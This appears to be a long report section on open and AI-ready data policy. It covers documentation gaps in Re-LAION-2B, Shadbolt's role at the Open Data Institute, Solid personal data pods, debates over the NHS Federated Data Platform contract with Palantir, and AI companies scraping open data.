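Suppose a developer wants to train a program to describe pictures in Welsh. She can load Re-LAION-2B with a few lines of code and use its language labels to pick out Welsh captions. But the files come with no introductory document, so she has to search LAION's blog and papers to learn how it gathered the pictures and what the measurements mean. LAION has also not dealt explicitly with faces, number plates and other personal details, so her employer's lawyers would probably tell her not to go ahead.

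LAION could fix most of this with better documentation. It would attach a guide that explains each column, counts the captions in each language and gives the history now scattered across its blog. It would then put the same information into Croissant, a standard format for describing AI datasets published by the industry consortium MLCommons. A Croissant record lists a dataset's files, the meaning of each column and the licence in a form that software can read. Hugging Face, the site that hosts Re-LAION-2B, generates a basic record automatically, so LAION would only have to fill it out. The developer's software could then check the licence and find the Welsh captions without her having to read the blog.

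To protect privacy, LAION would have to find and remove the entries that expose personal details. It cannot blur faces in the pictures because the dataset stores links to them on other people's websites. The developer could then use the remaining entries with much less legal risk.

"Unusable" is a relative term here, since LAION-5B had worse faults and still helped to produce a famous product. The criteria measure how easily and safely a stranger can use a dataset, but a determined company may put up with a lot of difficulty. The verdicts also depend on judgement, so a publisher cannot work out the result by counting the criteria met. Majithia and colleagues judged Re-LAION-2B not AI-ready although it met eight criteria in full, but they passed an entry on human insulin in the Protein Data Bank that met seven. The insulin entry failed no criterion outright, and privacy did not apply to it,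 which is a sensible reason to prefer it.

In December 2025 the institute added four criteria on governance. Publishers should write their rules in a form software can apply, say who is responsible for the data, name a public contact and explain how to get access. Few publishers are close to meeting the whole list. The Open Data Institute (2025) examined ten well-known open datasets and found that only one, a text collection called CommonCorpus, used the Croissant format. Some participants at the 2024 meeting, where Omar Benjelloun of Google presented the format, had already raised the cost of adopting it widely.

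In January 2026 officials based the four "pillars" of the UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* on the framework, and acknowledged doing so. This endorsement is not wholly independent, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose address the guidelines give for comments, had helped to fund the institute's programme.

The institute is now seeking users abroad. In September 2026 it joined the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a coalition that promotes open digital tools for development. It plans to consider nominating the framework for the alliance's public registry and to help set criteria for a collection of resources for responsible AI (Digital Public Goods Alliance, 2026).

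### Shadbolt's part in the programme

The influence on the official guidelines is documented, because the guidelines name the framework used. The evidence that Shadbolt influenced the institute's AI programme is rarely so direct. He chairs the board, which contributed to the 2023 strategy along with managers and staff. After his appearance in Parliament, the Open Data Institute published a post that quoted his remark about feedstock and noted that its new strategy "also recognises" that data can be biased. The post shows that Shadbolt's views match the strategy, but not which came first.

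The dates also leave it unclear whether Shadbolt's views shaped the strategy. The institute wrote that it was preparing the strategy in late 2022, before he testified, but the published text mentions Google's chatbot Bard, which Google announced in February 2023. The institute must therefore have revised the passages on AI in the same month as the hearing or shortly before publication. Shadbolt also introduced his point about data to the MPs as one of "our motivating principles at the Open Data Institute", so he may have been passing on the institute's view as much as forming it.

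That view predated generative AI. The institute had promoted open data since 2012, so under any chair it would have had good reason to say that AI depends on data. It acknowledged that its slogan, "Without data, there is no AI", was already circulating in the field.

Other people also shaped the work. The Open Data Institute announced that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, had given $250,000 towards the programme's launch and related research. The framework's developers debated whether it should define responsible data or only the technical requirements for using it. According to the Open Data Institute, they chose the technical requirements because groups disagree about what responsible governance means. Shadbolt is not one of the three authors listed on the second version. The announcement about the Digital Public Goods Alliance quotes Berners-Lee and Louise Burke,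 the chief executive, but not Shadbolt.

Shadbolt's clearest personal contribution was helping to write the 2026 article on AI-ready data and the paper on citizen queries. He therefore took part in the research as well as overseeing the organisation that did it, though it is unclear from his authorship whether either project was his idea.

Shadbolt's doubts about AGI have had no visible influence on the programme. Neither the institute's launch announcement nor its post about his testimony mentions AGI. This may only mean that an organisation concerned with data saw no need for a forecast, since a biased dataset does harm in a narrow system too. The closest the Open Data Institute comes to a position on advanced AI is in its December 2023 research agenda, which includes the question of whether, and at what point, to halt the development of AI if its risks grow too large or "uncontrollable".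 That question is in tension with Shadbolt's complaint about doom-mongering from around the same time.

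## Who should control data: individuals, nations or large companies

Only someone who controls a dataset can make it ready for AI or withhold it from developers. Shadbolt wants individuals to have more control over data about themselves (personal data sovereignty) and Britain to depend less on foreign companies to govern and use its data (national data sovereignty).

Individual and national control of data can each exist without the other. A British patient could keep her medical records on a server in Virginia and decide which doctors and apps may read them. She would control her data, although an American company could switch off the server. Britain could also take control of every patient's records by moving them onto British computers running British software, while giving patients no say in who reads them.

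### What a million apps revealed

In 2018 Shadbolt and colleagues at Oxford published *Third Party Tracking in the Mobile Ecosystem*, a study of about 959,000 apps from the American and British versions of Google's app store. They searched each app's code for web addresses belonging to trackers, which are companies other than the app's maker that collect data about its users. About nine in ten apps contained at least one. Trackers owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, appeared in 88% of the apps, and trackers owned by Facebook appeared in 43%. News apps and apps for children had among the most trackers.

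One large firm can collect data about a person through both a torch app and a game, even if she thinks she has dealt only with their two small developers. The study could not show how much data each app sent, because a tracker's address in the code proves only that the app could contact it. Its figures also describe the app store as it was in 2018. But they are good evidence that even in a market with hundreds of thousands of sellers, the data can end up with a handful of companies.

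### Berners-Lee's case for personal control

Berners-Lee set out his answer in *Why I gave the world wide web away for free*, an essay for the Guardian in September 2025. He had wanted a web that anyone could use without paying or asking permission. He argued that users have instead become the product on many platforms, because companies gather their data and pass it to others who use it to target them. He feared the same would happen with AI.

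He also made the practical complaint that a watch sends its owner's heart rate to one company and her bank card sends her spending to another, in different formats, so she cannot easily use the two together. Berners-Lee would like her to have an AI assistant, which he calls Charlie, that works for her under legal and professional duties similar to those of a doctor or lawyer. The assistant would need her data in one place and under her control.

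Tim Berners-Lee began Solid, a set of web standards that lets people store their data apart from the applications that use it, in a personal online data store, or "pod". The Open Data Institute describes data in Solid as "centralised around users instead of centralised around applications".

Suppose a woman with diabetes wants an AI assistant to book her clinic appointments.

1. She has an identity in the form of a web address, and proves that it is hers by logging in with a provider she trusts.
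2. Her calendar and health records are in her pod, which a company, a public body or she herself may host.
3. The assistant asks to read both.
4. She lets it read and add to her calendar and read her list of medicines, but refuses it the rest of her health records. The pod's server stores these permissions as rules.
5. Whenever the assistant requests a file, the server checks the rules and either sends the file or refuses.
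6. If she later withdraws permission, the next request fails. Her data is still in the pod, so she can switch to another assistant without entering it all again.

Withdrawing access blocks only future requests. The assistant's maker may already have copied her list of medicines, stored it in a log or used it to train a model, and Solid cannot delete those copies. The assistant can also guess what is in the records she withheld if, for example, her calendar lists "kidney clinic" every Tuesday. She must rely on the law or a contract to stop the company from keeping or selling what it has learned, and she may never find out if it breaks the rules.

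OpenSAFELY, the NHS research system, avoids much of this problem because researchers never receive the records themselves. A personal assistant could work similarly if its model ran beside the pod and sent out only the booking. That would protect people's data better than permission alone, but somebody would have to supply the computing power and check what left the pod.

### How the institute came to run Solid

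W3C's *A Short History of the Solid Protocol* traces Solid back to Berners-Lee's earlier research on Tabulator, a 2006 program for exploring linked data on the Web. According to the Open Data Institute, his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started Solid itself in 2015 with a grant from Mastercard, in collaboration with Oxford and a research institute in Qatar. The group released it the following year. In 2017 Berners-Lee co-founded a company, Inrupt, to develop it commercially.

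On 17 October 2024 Berners-Lee (2024) told Solid's volunteers by email that the Open Data Institute would "take responsibility for the organisation of the Solid Community" from that day. Inrupt (2024) welcomed the institute as a partner. Berners-Lee was then Inrupt's chief technology officer and a founder of the institute, so volunteers had reason to ask whose interests the institute would serve. Jesse Wright, who leads the institute's work on Solid, promised them that the institute would not impose changes to their mission or independence.

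Berners-Lee supplied the technology and announced the transfer, while Shadbolt contributed mainly through research. He leads Ethical Web and Data Architectures (EWADA), an Oxford project that aims to help people control and benefit from their data. In *Solid*, a 2025 slide deck, Wright describes himself as a doctoral student in that group and a former engineer at Inrupt, Berners-Lee's company. He thus connects Shadbolt's laboratory and Inrupt with the institute that Shadbolt and Berners-Lee founded.

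EWADA also states that its team, led by Shadbolt, contributed to the institute's five-year strategy and to its updated policy manifesto of September 2024. This is unusually direct evidence that his research influenced the institute's policy, although it comes from the project itself and does not specify what the team contributed. The manifesto's six principles are much the same as the strategy's. Personal control of data, EWADA's main aim, is not one of them, though it could help achieve several.

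### Will anyone use a pod?

Wide adoption of Solid has been promised for years. Meyer (2020), in *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee’s Solid data-privacy project enters the real world*, named the BBC and the NHS among its early adopters. More recently, the Open Data Institute pointed to NHS pilots in Greater Manchester that explored how patients could manage access to their records, a modest result given that the NHS was already trying Solid in 2020.

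The institute's best example is Flanders, where a public company called Athumi uses Solid to host the data of 6.5 million citizens. That is close to the region's whole population, so the figure probably counts everyone the service covers, not just people who have chosen to manage a pod. The example shows that Solid can work on a large scale when a government provides it, but not that Facebook or Google would accept it. They have little reason to, since their customers could then leave more easily. In September 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance announced that the institute would look for places where Solid could strengthen existing public digital tools, which suggests that the institute is still looking for users.

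Even a popular pod could burden its owner with decisions. The Open Data Institute imagines a person allowing her employer to see her national insurance number and bank details, and calls the choice "easy peasy". It is easy because she needs to be paid and so has no real choice. A person with 50 apps would face many requests with less obvious answers, and would probably approve most of them, as people now accept cookies. An app could also refuse to work unless its user agreed to everything.

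Supporters can reply that people need not make each decision themselves. A patients' charity could recommend settings, or an assistant like Charlie could refuse unreasonable requests on its owner's behalf. Governments could also forbid apps from demanding data they do not need. These remedies are sensible, but they depend on trustworthy intermediaries and enforceable rules, which would do some good even without pods. Solid adds a practical way for people to leave a provider and take their data with them.

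### From a sovereign race to sovereign capabilities

Shadbolt appears to have changed his mind about national control. In his Thought Economics interview during the pandemic, he worried about "a narrative around sovereign AI" in which countries felt they had to compete with China. In February 2023, he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Britain needed to think about "investing in sovereign capabilities".

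Shadbolt recalled the Alvey programme, which the government funded in the 1980s after Japan announced plans for a new generation of parallel computers. Britain then had its own computer makers, such as ICL. By 2023 he was mainly concerned about computing power for university researchers, who needed it for original research and to test the big companies' models. Wendy Hall, who testified with him, went further and called for a British large language model, which she thought would be especially valuable if trained on NHS data.

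These are mostly different ideas. A country can give its universities a powerful computer without trying to beat China, and independent tests of AI are useful whoever is ahead. But Shadbolt also told the MPs that Britain needed "an ability to compete both in hardware and in software terms", which sounds more like the race he had warned against.

The Open Data Institute advertised a July 2026 event with Shadbolt about the risks of leaving a country's data with a few large corporations, and whether "smaller, mid-range models trained on national data" could be an alternative. Such a model might answer questions about British benefits or hospital procedures well enough, at a cost the country could afford. It would be less useful for difficult research or programming, where the largest models are considerably better.

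Training a model in Britain would not make it independent either. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* reports that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. A decision made in Seattle could still stop a British model in a British data centre from working. The House of Lords Library notes that some people therefore think complete digital sovereignty is unrealistic and favour international collaboration and open technology. Shadbolt's evidence on the NHS a month before the event was close to that position.

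### The NHS Federated Data Platform

Hospitals keep waiting lists, test results and theatre schedules in separate systems. The Federated Data Platform sits above these systems and lets staff search them together. Powell's *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026) explains that each participating hospital trust and local health board has its own version and remains legally responsible for the data in it, while NHS England runs a national one. A group led by Palantir, an American company that also works for armed forces and US immigration enforcement, won the contract in 2023. The Health and Social Care Committee's *NHS Federated Data Platform* (2026) values the contract at £330 million over up to seven years. The first term was to end in March 2027.

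Shadbolt gave evidence to the Health and Social Care Committee on 16 June 2026. He supported the idea of a federated platform and focused on whether the NHS could change its supplier. He paid particular attention to the "canonical data model", a common way of representing everything from dates to medical terms.

Suppose one hospital counts a bed as free when a doctor discharges the patient, and another when the patient leaves the ward. A program that adds up free beds across both will give a misleading total until somebody sets a single definition. Any supplier can use that definition if the NHS owns it and keeps it in an open format, but if it exists only inside Palantir's software, a new supplier has to work out that definition and thousands of others again.

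Palantir's product has its own ontology, a scheme of terms and relationships that, for example, links patients to beds. Shadbolt told the MPs that this was "not a unique piece of IP" and that the medical profession had agreed its own standards. But NHS experts and Palantir's engineers had both worked on the platform, so it was hard to tell what was open and what was proprietary. He advised the committee to make sure that the NHS's model contained no supplier's intellectual property, and to get warranties confirming this. He also questioned whether rival firms could offer applications on the platform, and said that a genuine contest was "not the situation we have at the moment".

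Matt Hennessy, the chief data and analytics officer for NHS Greater Manchester, compared Palantir's platform to a bank vault where each hospital has a safety deposit box. A hospital that moves to another vault can take its contents but has to leave behind some of the tools it used to build them. Hospitals that had little technology before Palantir arrived are the most at risk of being stuck with the platform.

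Shadbolt identified another difficulty in leaving the supplier, which had learned a great deal about how hospitals work and which questions they use their data to answer. He wanted the NHS to find a way to keep this knowledge, which taxpayers had paid for. The MP Martin Wrigley later said that the contract gives "know-how" entirely to Palantir. If so, the NHS might have to teach the next supplier from the beginning, even if it owned every record and definition.

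When Shadbolt was asked whether British companies could replace Palantir if ministers ended the contract, he said that "fully sovereign is a stretch". Greater Manchester had built a comparable system from components made by several suppliers, not all of them British. He thought the country had the talent to produce an equivalent but doubted it could do so quickly. He also did not think British ownership would be enough to earn public trust. "It is not enough to rely on intent or goodwill," he said, and recommended designs that limit who can use data and for what. He wanted even stricter controls if researchers were to use the records.

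This is a more useful idea of sovereignty than buying software from a British supplier. A British supplier that kept its data model secret could make it as hard for the NHS to switch as an American one could. But open standards do not settle every question of national control, because a foreign government could still put pressure on a foreign supplier during the contract.

### The minister's defence and the extension

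Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, told the same hearing that the NHS controlled its data and decided who could use it. She said the NHS was "not locked into Palantir" because it owned the intellectual property in the tools and could transfer them. Other parts of government had already left Palantir contracts. Ayub Bhayat, an official, added that the NHS also owned the canonical data model. Gill said officials had looked for British companies that could do the work before the tender and found none. She also argued that "the NHS cannot operate a procurement system based on political preference".

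Gill's answer on ownership met part of Shadbolt's concern, but he had asked how easily the NHS could use what it owned without Palantir. Her colleague Rob Thompson said that changing supplier could take one to three years, during which the NHS would have to stop developing the existing platform. On access, *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir* (McDonald, 2026) reports that Gill apologised because an official assessment had wrongly implied that only NHS staff could see certain identifiable data. Some contractors could see it too, although she said they needed a legitimate purpose and their access was temporary and audited.

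In July the committee recommended that the government drop the platform at the first opportunity. According to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026), the committee's reasons were public mistrust, doubts about the platform's benefits and the existence of alternatives. Mistrust could lead patients to withhold their records, which would damage the service whether or not their fears were justified. NHS England had published figures showing shorter waits after hospitals adopted the platform, but then acknowledged that it had not controlled for other causes. As an example of the difficulty, Hennessy had told the MPs that a hospital can shorten its list quickly by removing people who have died or already had treatment, without seeing anyone else sooner.

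The committee went further than Shadbolt, who had not asked ministers to end the contract. In November the government extended it to 2029. Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that a review had found changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive. So the NHS had a legal right to leave but could not use it in time, which is very close to the lock-in that Gill had denied.

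The new health minister, James Frith, called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take 18 months. It will emphasise open standards and wants more room for British technology, but foreign firms may bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. Writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Hegarty (2026) objected that ministers could have ended the contract but chose to continue it.

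Frith's emphasis on open standards matches Shadbolt's advice, though Hennessy and others had argued for the same thing. The NHS will face the same problem in the 2030s unless the new contract contains the warranties Shadbolt asked for. An independent evaluation of the platform is not due to finish until 2029, so its final results may come too late to affect the choice of supplier.

### When AI companies take open data

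Shadbolt wants the NHS's data model to be open but its patients' records to be closely guarded. Open data is a harder case for him, because a publisher cannot ban companies from copying all of it to train commercial AI models and still call it open by the institute's definition.

Shadbolt has long known that openness can make a company rich. He reminded the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2023 that Google's first search engine depended on links that millions of people had put on their web pages. He presented this as a success, because Google gave the public a better way to find those pages. An AI model trained on the same pages can answer a question without sending the reader to any of them.

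Copying by AI companies matters most for resources that depend on their visitors. If a company copies a bus timetable, the buses run as before and more people may catch them. But Wikipedia needs readers, because some of them become editors or donors. Scraping, the automatic copying of web pages in bulk, also costs Wikipedia money, so a volunteer project is in effect paying to supply some of the world's richest companies. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic.

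The Open Data Institute acknowledged the problem in its notice for the July 2026 event. It listed scraping as a threat to the Web's shared resources and asked how the case for open data "holds up in a world where that same openness can be exploited". It still supports openness, and its 2024 manifesto calls open data a foundation. Shadbolt thinks public facts and the standards that let systems work together should normally be open, while personal records should be kept under control and some sensitive data should be available only for approved analysis. He told the MPs in 2023 that he was not "an open data revolutionary", and that data should serve "a public as well as a private good". This position does not cover what a company owes in return for using open data.

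A more fundamental objection is that open data helps the largest firms most. A student and Google can both download every dataset on a government portal, but only Google has the computers to train a leading model on them and the private data to combine with them. Equal access can therefore widen the gap between them.

Closing the data could easily make this worse, because if publishers charged for it, Google could pay but the student could not. Publishers could instead keep the data free and charge heavy users for fast, reliable delivery, as Wikimedia already does through a commercial service. That would recover some of the cost of scraping but would not reduce the advantage in computing power. To do that, the government would have to give universities and smaller firms computers as well as data, which Shadbolt asked for in 2023.
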